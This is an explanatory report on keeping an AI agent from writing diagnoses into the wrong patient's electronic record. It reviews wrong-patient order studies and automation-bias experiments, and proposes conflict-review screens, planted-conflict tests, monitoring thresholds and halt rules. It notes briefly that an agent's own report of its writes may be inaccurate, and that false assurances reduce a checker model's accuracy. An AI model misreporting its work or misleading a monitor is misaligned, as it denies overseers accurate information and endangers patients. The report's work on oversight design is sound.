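Unlike typing, a photograph doesn't interrupt the clinician. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 2.56 million orders from a Boston emergency department whose staff had begun photographing patients at registration. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the record displayed a photograph and 186 when it didn't. After adjustment for urgency and other factors, the odds were 43% lower with a photograph. The adjustment made the benefit look larger, probably because staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, who had fewer wrong-patient orders anyway.

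*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that patient photographs were associated with 40% lower adjusted odds of retract-and-reorder events in 3.4 million ordering sessions at three children's hospitals.

Neither study assigned photographs at random, and the changes in overall error rates don't fit the observed effect of photographs very well. In Boston, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 26 percentage points in the year after the campaign began. If each photograph lowered the error rate by the observed 53 per 100,000, the overall rate should have fallen by about 14 per 100,000, but the reported trend implies a fall of only about 2. At the children's hospitals, the overall rate fell by 24% after the full rollout. Probably no more than a third of sessions in that period had a photograph, which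 would explain a fall of about 16%. Photographs probably help, but how much is uncertain.

Photographs can also be missing where patients need them most. At the children's hospitals, intensive care had about twice the odds of a wrong-patient event, but its patients had 55% lower odds of having a photograph. Black and Hispanic patients were also less likely to have one, and staff didn't photograph babies under six months.

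Even so, the revised US government guidance on patient identification rates its recommendation to display photographs as "strong". Weatherford and colleagues, who describe the revision, also cite a simulation in which people noticed wrong-patient errors sooner when the record included a photograph. (Adelman and Salmasian are among the researchers who revised the guidance, so they helped to grade evidence from their own studies.)

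The photograph has to come from the record that the agent would change. Osei's face next to Keller's name would alert even a reviewer who had met neither patient. If both patients were women of similar age, the photograph would help only a reviewer who knew Keller.

Designers can also make text more distinctive. Hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient event fell by 36% after a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit switched to names built on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". This was another before-and-after study. The old names also show a weakness of typed identifiers. The typing step in the 2013 trial couldn't have told these two babies apart, because both are girls with the initials BJ and both may be a few days old. A typing step should ask for a field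 that differs between the patients a reviewer might confuse. When an agent's write raises a conflict, the software already has both candidates' details and can choose that field.

### A plausible restriction that made no difference

Limiting clinicians to one open record at a time seems sensible if interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders. Some clinicians described switching records to deal with an interruption and then placing their next order in the wrong one. Federal guidance recommended a one-record limit in 2016, based mostly on expert opinion.

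*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, a trial published in 2019, tested the idea by randomly assigning 3,356 clinicians to software that let them open either one record or up to four at once. The table shows how many sessions per 100,000 included a wrong-patient order.

| Setting | One record | Up to four | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
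| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70–1.28) |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90–1.20) |

One weakness of the trial is that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so the two groups often worked in the same way. But in the emergency department that share was only 34.5%, and the restriction made no difference there either. If the restriction had prevented 40% of errors in the department's other sessions, the reduction that typing achieved in the earlier trial, the department's odds ratio would have been about 0.74, which is outside the confidence interval, though a smaller benefit is still possible.

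The restriction also created risks. Weatherford and colleagues report that some clinicians got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and the revised guidance no longer recommends a limit. Clinicians thought the unrestricted software was more efficient, but a follow-up study of 2,556 of them found no difference, according to TechTarget's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds*. People may work around a measure because they believe it slows them down, even if it doesn't.

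A similar rule for reviewing an agent's work could do more harm, because a reviewer who can see only one record can't compare Keller's number with her earlier visits, or her name with the name on Osei's record.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

A forcing step in an interface makes people think or check something themselves before they can accept an output. They might have to type the patient's initials, or make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research that found deciding first reduces over-reliance. That benefit may not carry over to clinicians, since Xu and colleagues found that physicians' final accuracy was about the same whether they saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision.

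Liu and Gao also cite evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters. Suppose a check takes *t* seconds, the reviewer believes that a share *p* of writes are wrong, and the reviewer would spend *L* seconds to prevent one error. The check seems worthwhile to the reviewer if

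*t* < *p* × *L*.

If the reviewer expects one error in 200 writes and would spend ten minutes to prevent one, the limit is 3 seconds. Opening a second record might take 20 seconds, so the reviewer skips it. Comparing two names side by side takes about one second, so the reviewer does it. (These figures are invented, and few people would do the sum, but they respond to effort in roughly this way.)

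An explanation helps only if it reduces *t*. A reviewer who spends a few seconds reading "I matched this visit to Maria Keller by name and date of birth" must still open the other record. Showing Osei's details on the review screen makes that lookup unnecessary. A screen that displays the comparison needs no further explanation of the patient match.

If a hospital instead uses a second language model to question the agent's claims, Liu and Gao's experiment suggests that telling the model to be sceptical isn't enough. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, improved results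 at first, but the improvement didn't replicate on new data.

Checking each note separately and showing the model which ones were false worked better. It raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance. The experiment involved models and code, so it is weak evidence of how physicians behave. But it supports checking an assurance such as "filed in Maria Keller's record" as a separate step, which ordinary software can do for record numbers.

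### Which measure suits which failure

A reviewer may not look at the conflicting field, may look without taking it in, or may notice the conflict and discount it. The trials counted errors but did not separate these causes, so the pairings below are partly inference.

| Why the check fails | Measures most likely to help | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer doesn't look | Typed identifiers, both sources in view | Randomized trial of typing, 40% lower odds |
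| The reviewer looks without taking it in | Photograph, distinctive names, marked digit | Observational studies of photographs, 40% to 43% lower odds; before-and-after study of names, 36% lower; no trial of marked digits |
| The reviewer discounts the conflict | Record owner's name and date of birth, an easy way to hold the write | No direct trial |

Discounting has the weakest evidence and probably needs the strictest safeguard. The Bronx hospital's software blocked the order after a second wrong answer, which makes it harder to dismiss a mismatch as only a duplicate record.

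Physicians will accept a blocked approval more easily if they have an alternative to approving. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that medical AI interfaces should make disagreement easy and require explicit, documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the record. The essay presents no data, but the first proposal is easy to implement. If approval takes one click and holding the write takes a telephone call, tired reviewers will mostly approve.

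### The redesigned screen for Maria Keller

If the agent again tries to file Keller's atrial fibrillation under number 4071856, the software compares the identity fields, stops the write, and shows the conflict to the physician who treated her.

| | Patient checked in | Header of the visit | Record that would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Maria Keller | Maria Keller | **Daniel Osei** |
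| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | 14 March 1961 | **2 November 1989** |
| MRN | 40718**3**6 | 40718**5**6 | 40718**5**6 |

All three columns are useful. If the screen showed only the first two, the physician would see one different digit and might assume a duplicate record. If it showed only the last two, the record numbers would match, and a physician who compared only the numbers would approve. The first column shows which number the agent should have used, and the third shows whose record is about to change.

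The review would then go as follows.

1. The physician sees the three columns before the agent's message. The software fills them from the registration system, the visit header and the record itself.
2. The software marks every field that differs, including the single digit, and states whose number it is.
3. The physician chooses between "File in Maria Keller's record" and "Hold and ask registration". Neither option is preselected, and pressing Enter does nothing. There is no button to approve the original write.
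4. If the physician chooses Keller's record, the software hides the columns and asks for the patient's initials and year of birth.
5. The software compares the answer with the record that will now change. If they match, it files the code and logs the choice. If they don't, it holds the write for registration staff.

The advice to remove the default approval rests on judgement, because none of these trials isolated the effect of a preselected button. A reviewer who presses Enter out of habit should not be able to change a record. Even when the conflict is this obvious, the fourth step catches a physician who clicks the wrong button or has the wrong patient in mind. If Keller shared her initials and birth year with the other patient, the software would ask for her full date of birth or another field that differs.

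The third column also shows Osei's details to a physician who may have no reason to see them. A hospital could show only his initials and year of birth, which are enough to prove that he isn't Keller. When two patients are harder to tell apart, it would need to show more or leave the case to registration staff.

Most writes won't have a conflict, and their screen can be much shorter. If the fields agree and staff can easily undo the write, the physician needs only the name, date of birth and photograph from the target record, and buttons to approve or hold. If the write is hard to undo, such as a drug order that a nurse may carry out within minutes, the physician should type the identifiers even though the fields agree.

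### The price of asking every time

It might seem safer to require typing for every write. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. In the Bronx it added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 for clinicians who were more familiar with it. If a step takes *t* seconds, the error rate without it is *e*, and it prevents a share *r* of errors, then

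seconds spent per error prevented = *t* / (*e* × *r*).

The table applies this to the approximate error rates in the 2019 trial, with *t* = 6.6 and *r* = 40% in every setting.

| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 | Hours of typing per error prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency department | 160 | 2.9 |
| Inpatient | 185 | 2.5 |
| Outpatient | 8 | 57 |

Green and colleagues' delay took 1.5 hours of physicians' time per error prevented and averaged 2.1 minutes per shift, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two minutes per shift is easy to justify in a busy emergency department, but the 1.5-hour figure counts errors that clinicians would have caught anyway. If clinicians catch nine wrong-patient orders for every one they miss, and the delay prevents both kinds equally well, preventing one missed error takes ten times as long. That may still be worthwhile for dangerous drugs, but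 it is hard to justify for every routine write in an outpatient clinic.

For an agent, whether typing is worth the time depends on whether software checks identity before the review. Suppose 50 of 10,000 writes have identity conflicts and reviewers miss 41% of the conflicts that reach them, as in the earlier example. Typing for every write would take about 18 hours. Without a software check, about 20 errors would get through, and typing would prevent 8 of them if it worked as well as in the trial, which is a little over 2 hours per prevented error. If a software check had already caught 45 of the 50 conflicts, only about 2 errors would get through, and typing would prevent less than one, at a rate of about 22 hours per prevented error. Requiring typing only for writes that the check stopped would take about 27 minutes in total, even if the check also stopped 200 correct writes.

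A hospital with a tested identity check can require typing only for conflicts and for writes that are hard to undo. Until a hospital has such a check, the case for requiring typing every time is much stronger.

Typing may also become less effective with repetition. Garrod and colleagues describe clinicians whose ordering software required so many clicks that they began clicking inattentively. Clinicians override more than 90% of alerts in some systems, and overriding can become a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Typing requires more attention than clicking, but it can become routine too. The Bronx clinicians who learned to finish in 4.0 seconds may have become faster, or may have been thinking less about the patient. Adelman's trial lasted about six months and the Bronx pilot eight weeks, so neither can show whether typing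 still prevents errors after several years.

Asking reviewers to type only after a conflict keeps the step rare, so when they see it, they know something may be wrong. But they may take a screen without it as proof that the record is right. One clinician quoted in the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed already relied on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders. The short screen should therefore list which fields the software compared, and the software should require typing if it couldn't compare the record number or date of birth.

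## Train reviewers, test them with planted conflicts and monitor the result

Even with a good review screen, a hospital will want to train its reviewers and remind them that they are responsible for what they approve. Training and reminders have both had mixed results in experiments, so the hospital also needs to measure how many conflicts its own reviewers miss.

### Explaining the errors

Skitka's second study used the same flight simulation as her first, with 48 students flying alone and 96 flying in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce 6 events and gave 6 wrong instructions.

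The students received one of three kinds of training. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others were told that they had to. The rest were also told that they had to check, and were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Could check | 3.84 |
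| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with both errors explained | 2.59 |

Students who had heard about the two errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. The order to check made no significant difference on its own. The drop from 3.84 to 2.59 reflects both the order and the explanation, so the drop from 3.31 to 2.59, or about 22%, is a fairer estimate of what the explanation added.

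Even with the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, and the students' result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The result also fits the trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice.

None of the training reduced omission errors, and students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events. Perhaps people recall their training when they see a wrong instruction, but nothing appears on the screen to remind them when the aid misses an event. If an agent asks for review only of the visits it has flagged, training may do little to help reviewers catch errors in the others.

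Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. In the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs and solo pilots were equally likely to make both kinds of error. This is surprising, because if each person independently missed 31% of the events, the average in this study, a pair would miss only about 10%. However, the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and people often put less effort into a task they share. A hospital that adds a second approver to the same screen shouldn't expect to halve its errors. Someone who asks the patient for a date of birth would probably help more, because the patient is a separate source of information.

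### Letting reviewers experience a failure

Reviewers may learn more from experiencing a failure than from being told about one. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students and an earlier version of the space capsule simulation. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for 2 of the 10 faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they found out.

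In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults. It then raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only heard that failures could occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

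Students who had experienced missed alarms also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, 19.06 a minute compared with 14.43. But they were no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses during practice made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't seem to make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Practice with one kind of failure seems to help people only with that kind.

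Reviewers of an agent's work should therefore practice on both kinds. In one exercise, the agent could report filing codes in Maria Keller's record when the number belongs to Daniel Osei. In another, it could omit a conflicting visit from its list of flagged items. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, similarly recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, along with structured checks for contradictions.

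The percentages in the table are imprecise because each group had only about ten students. The students also took the test on the same day as the training, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. A hospital would be wise to repeat the exercises.

### Whether responsibility makes people check

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability protects pilots from automation bias. Making the pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

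That correlation doesn't show that a sense of responsibility causes checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The experiment may also have added little to the responsibility pilots already feel, and the same could be true of physicians.

A later experiment was more encouraging. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. However, results from students doing a short visual task are weak evidence of how clinicians with a long queue would behave. A policy that makes clinicians responsible for every approval is also little evidence that they check each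 one.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A physician who approved the write to Osei's record might sincerely recall that the numbers matched. After an incident, investigators should reconstruct the screen from the logs before relying on anyone's memory of it.

### A test with planted conflicts

The safest place to test is a copy of the record system that contains only invented patients. It should have the same agent, tools and screens as the real one.

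1. Prepare a set of ordinary visits and alter some of them. Replace the whole header with another patient's in some, change one digit of the MRN in others, and shift the age in the rest.
2. Keep most visits sound, and include harmless mismatches such as a former surname or two linked numbers for one patient.
3. Run the agent alone and inspect the records afterwards, because its own report may be wrong.
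4. Give the visits to reviewers without the agent's flags or messages.
5. Give them to other reviewers with the flags and messages.
6. Count misses and false stops separately for each kind of alteration.

The tester should assign reviewers at random. The software identity check must be off for these comparisons, because it would stop most conflicts before a reviewer saw them. A final run with the check on tests the whole arrangement.

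Suppose the test produces these invented results.

| | Misses in 100 conflicts | False stops in 1,000 sound visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 60 | 5 |
| Reviewer alone | 20 | 10 |
| Agent and reviewer together | 25 | 8 |

If the agent and reviewers had failed independently, together they would have missed only 12 conflicts. They missed 25, more than reviewers missed alone, which suggests that reviewers checked less because the agent was there. Without the fourth step, the hospital would know only that the agent caught 40 conflicts and would probably conclude that it helped.

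Counting false stops shows whether a new screen has made people more perceptive or only more reluctant to approve.

### How many conflicts to plant

A difference between 20 and 25 misses in 100 could easily be chance. A hospital would need about 1,100 conflicts in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 25%. It would need far fewer to show that a miss rate is low.

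If the true miss rate is *m* and the results are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* conflicts is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 conflicts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A test with no misses in 300 is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the true miss rate is below about 1%. For a test of *n* conflicts with no misses, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/*n*.

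| Planted conflicts | Misses | Upper limit for the true miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

The limit applies only to the mix of conflicts in the test. If 100 of the 300 had a wrong digit, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for wrong digits is below about 3%. A hospital that wants a 1% limit for each kind of conflict needs to plant 300 of each.

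Results from the same person aren't independent either, since someone who misses one wrong digit will probably miss others. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of conflicts by

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*,

where *k* is the number of conflicts per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between one reviewer's results. If ten reviewers each judge 30 conflicts and *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 conflicts are worth only about 77, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. It is better to have more reviewers with fewer conflicts each. Similarly, running an agent 300 times on one altered visit says little about other visits.

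### Why a test full of conflicts flatters reviewers

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They may stop searching sooner because they seldom find anything, and they may also need stronger evidence before deciding that something is wrong.

A simple model shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose a quick glance gives the reviewer an impression of how badly two records disagree. On a numerical scale, it averages 0 when the fields agree and 3 when they conflict, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer stops a write if the impression is above a limit *c*. If a share *q* of writes has a conflict, the limit that produces the fewest errors overall is

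*c* = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*].

| Writes with a conflict | Limit | Conflicts missed | Sound writes stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 5% | 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 3.26 | 60% | 0.05% |

The reviewer sees equally well in every row, but misses far more conflicts when they are rare. This assumes that a miss is no worse than a false stop. A reviewer who considered a miss 20 times as bad would do better, but the miss rate would still rise from under 1% in the top row to about 23% in the bottom one. (The model's numbers are invented, and a reviewer who reads both names carefully would do much better than one who glances.)

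Experience during the test also makes people more alert. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had only heard about failures missed the first unannounced fault far more often than the next one. The tester should therefore score each reviewer's first planted conflict separately. Even if 20 reviewers all catch their first conflict, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

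It also helps to start with several cases that contain no errors. According to Sánchez, the first 10 suggestions in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues were all correct, to establish the system's credibility.

A fully realistic test would take a lot of reviewers' time. At one conflict in 200 writes, planting 300 conflicts requires 60,000 reviews, or about 83 hours at five seconds each. At one in 20, it takes 6,000 reviews and about 8 hours. A hospital could use the shorter test to learn which kinds of conflict reviewers miss, then add a few planted conflicts to ordinary work to estimate how often they miss them.

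Conflicts planted in ordinary work must involve invented patients, and the software must discard the writes whatever the reviewer decides. The planted conflicts must also bypass the identity check, which would otherwise flag them on the screen. Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not when, and should see the result immediately. The tests then also provide practice, because they make conflicts less rare and let reviewers experience failures without harming anyone.

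### What to monitor, and when to halt

Before the agent goes live, a hospital should decide what will halt it, while there is no backlog to make people reluctant to stop it. The limits below are suggestions based on judgement and arithmetic, since none of the experiments above tested such rules.

| What to monitor | When to stop the agent writing |
| --- | --- |
| Planted conflicts that the software check should stop | One gets through |
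| Planted conflicts that reviewers should catch | Reviewers miss 6 or more of 40 in a month |
| Share of writes that the software check stops | It changes sharply and nobody can explain why |
| Entries traced back to the visit they came from | One is in the wrong patient's record |

The limit for the software check is strict because a fixed rule should stop every conflict it covers. If one gets through, the rule or the data it receives has changed. Planted conflicts can also show whether a fall in the number of stops reflects fewer conflicts or a fault, such as a software update that leaves the date of birth blank.

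People will miss some conflicts, so their limit has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 6 misses out of 40 planted conflicts a month. Reviewers who miss 5% on average will reach it in only about 1.4% of months. If their miss rate rises to 20%, they will reach it in about 84% of months. A hospital that wants to detect smaller changes needs to plant more conflicts.

Tracing a random sample of entries back to their visits often misses rare errors. If 17 writes in 10,000 go to the wrong record, a sample of 300 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Software can instead run overnight and compare every entry with the registration data for its visit. This check would also find errors that the retract-and-reorder measure misses.

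The hospital should also repeat the relevant tests before using a new model, prompt, search tool or screen in patient care, because each can change how often the agent or the reviewer misses a conflict.

When a limit is reached, the agent can keep drafting entries while staff file them by hand. The hospital should then recheck every write since the last successful test, starting with drug orders and other entries that someone may already have acted on. It can do this only if the log shows which visit each write came from and which record it changed.

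### What the law asks

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission text, consolidated on 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's limitations, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely.

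These requirements support several of the measures above, including monitoring and a way to halt the agent. But awareness of automation bias protects only modestly against it, as Skitka's second study showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a provider explains automation bias in a manual, the hospital still decides how many writes a physician has to review in an hour.

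Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification and generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't cover patient records. If a hospital adopted a similar one, it would be important for the reviewers to check separately, because Skitka's pairs worked together at one screen.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only files diagnosis codes may fall into neither group, so a hospital should ask the vendor how it has classified the product and why.

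In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The current version is dated 29 January and replaced one from 6 January. According to the FDA, such software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
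3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The criteria come from a statute, but the FDA's interpretation of them isn't binding.

In its 6 January revision, the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions that had affected whether software met the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The National Law Review reports that the agency now considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision under the fourth criterion. Both accounts describe that revision, so a vendor should check them against the current text.

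The fourth criterion resembles what a good review screen does, but it concerns the basis for a medical recommendation. An agent that copies a code into a record may not be making a recommendation, and none of the four criteria refers to patient identity. Software could show a physician every reason for diagnosing atrial fibrillation without showing that the diagnosis is about to go into Daniel Osei's record.
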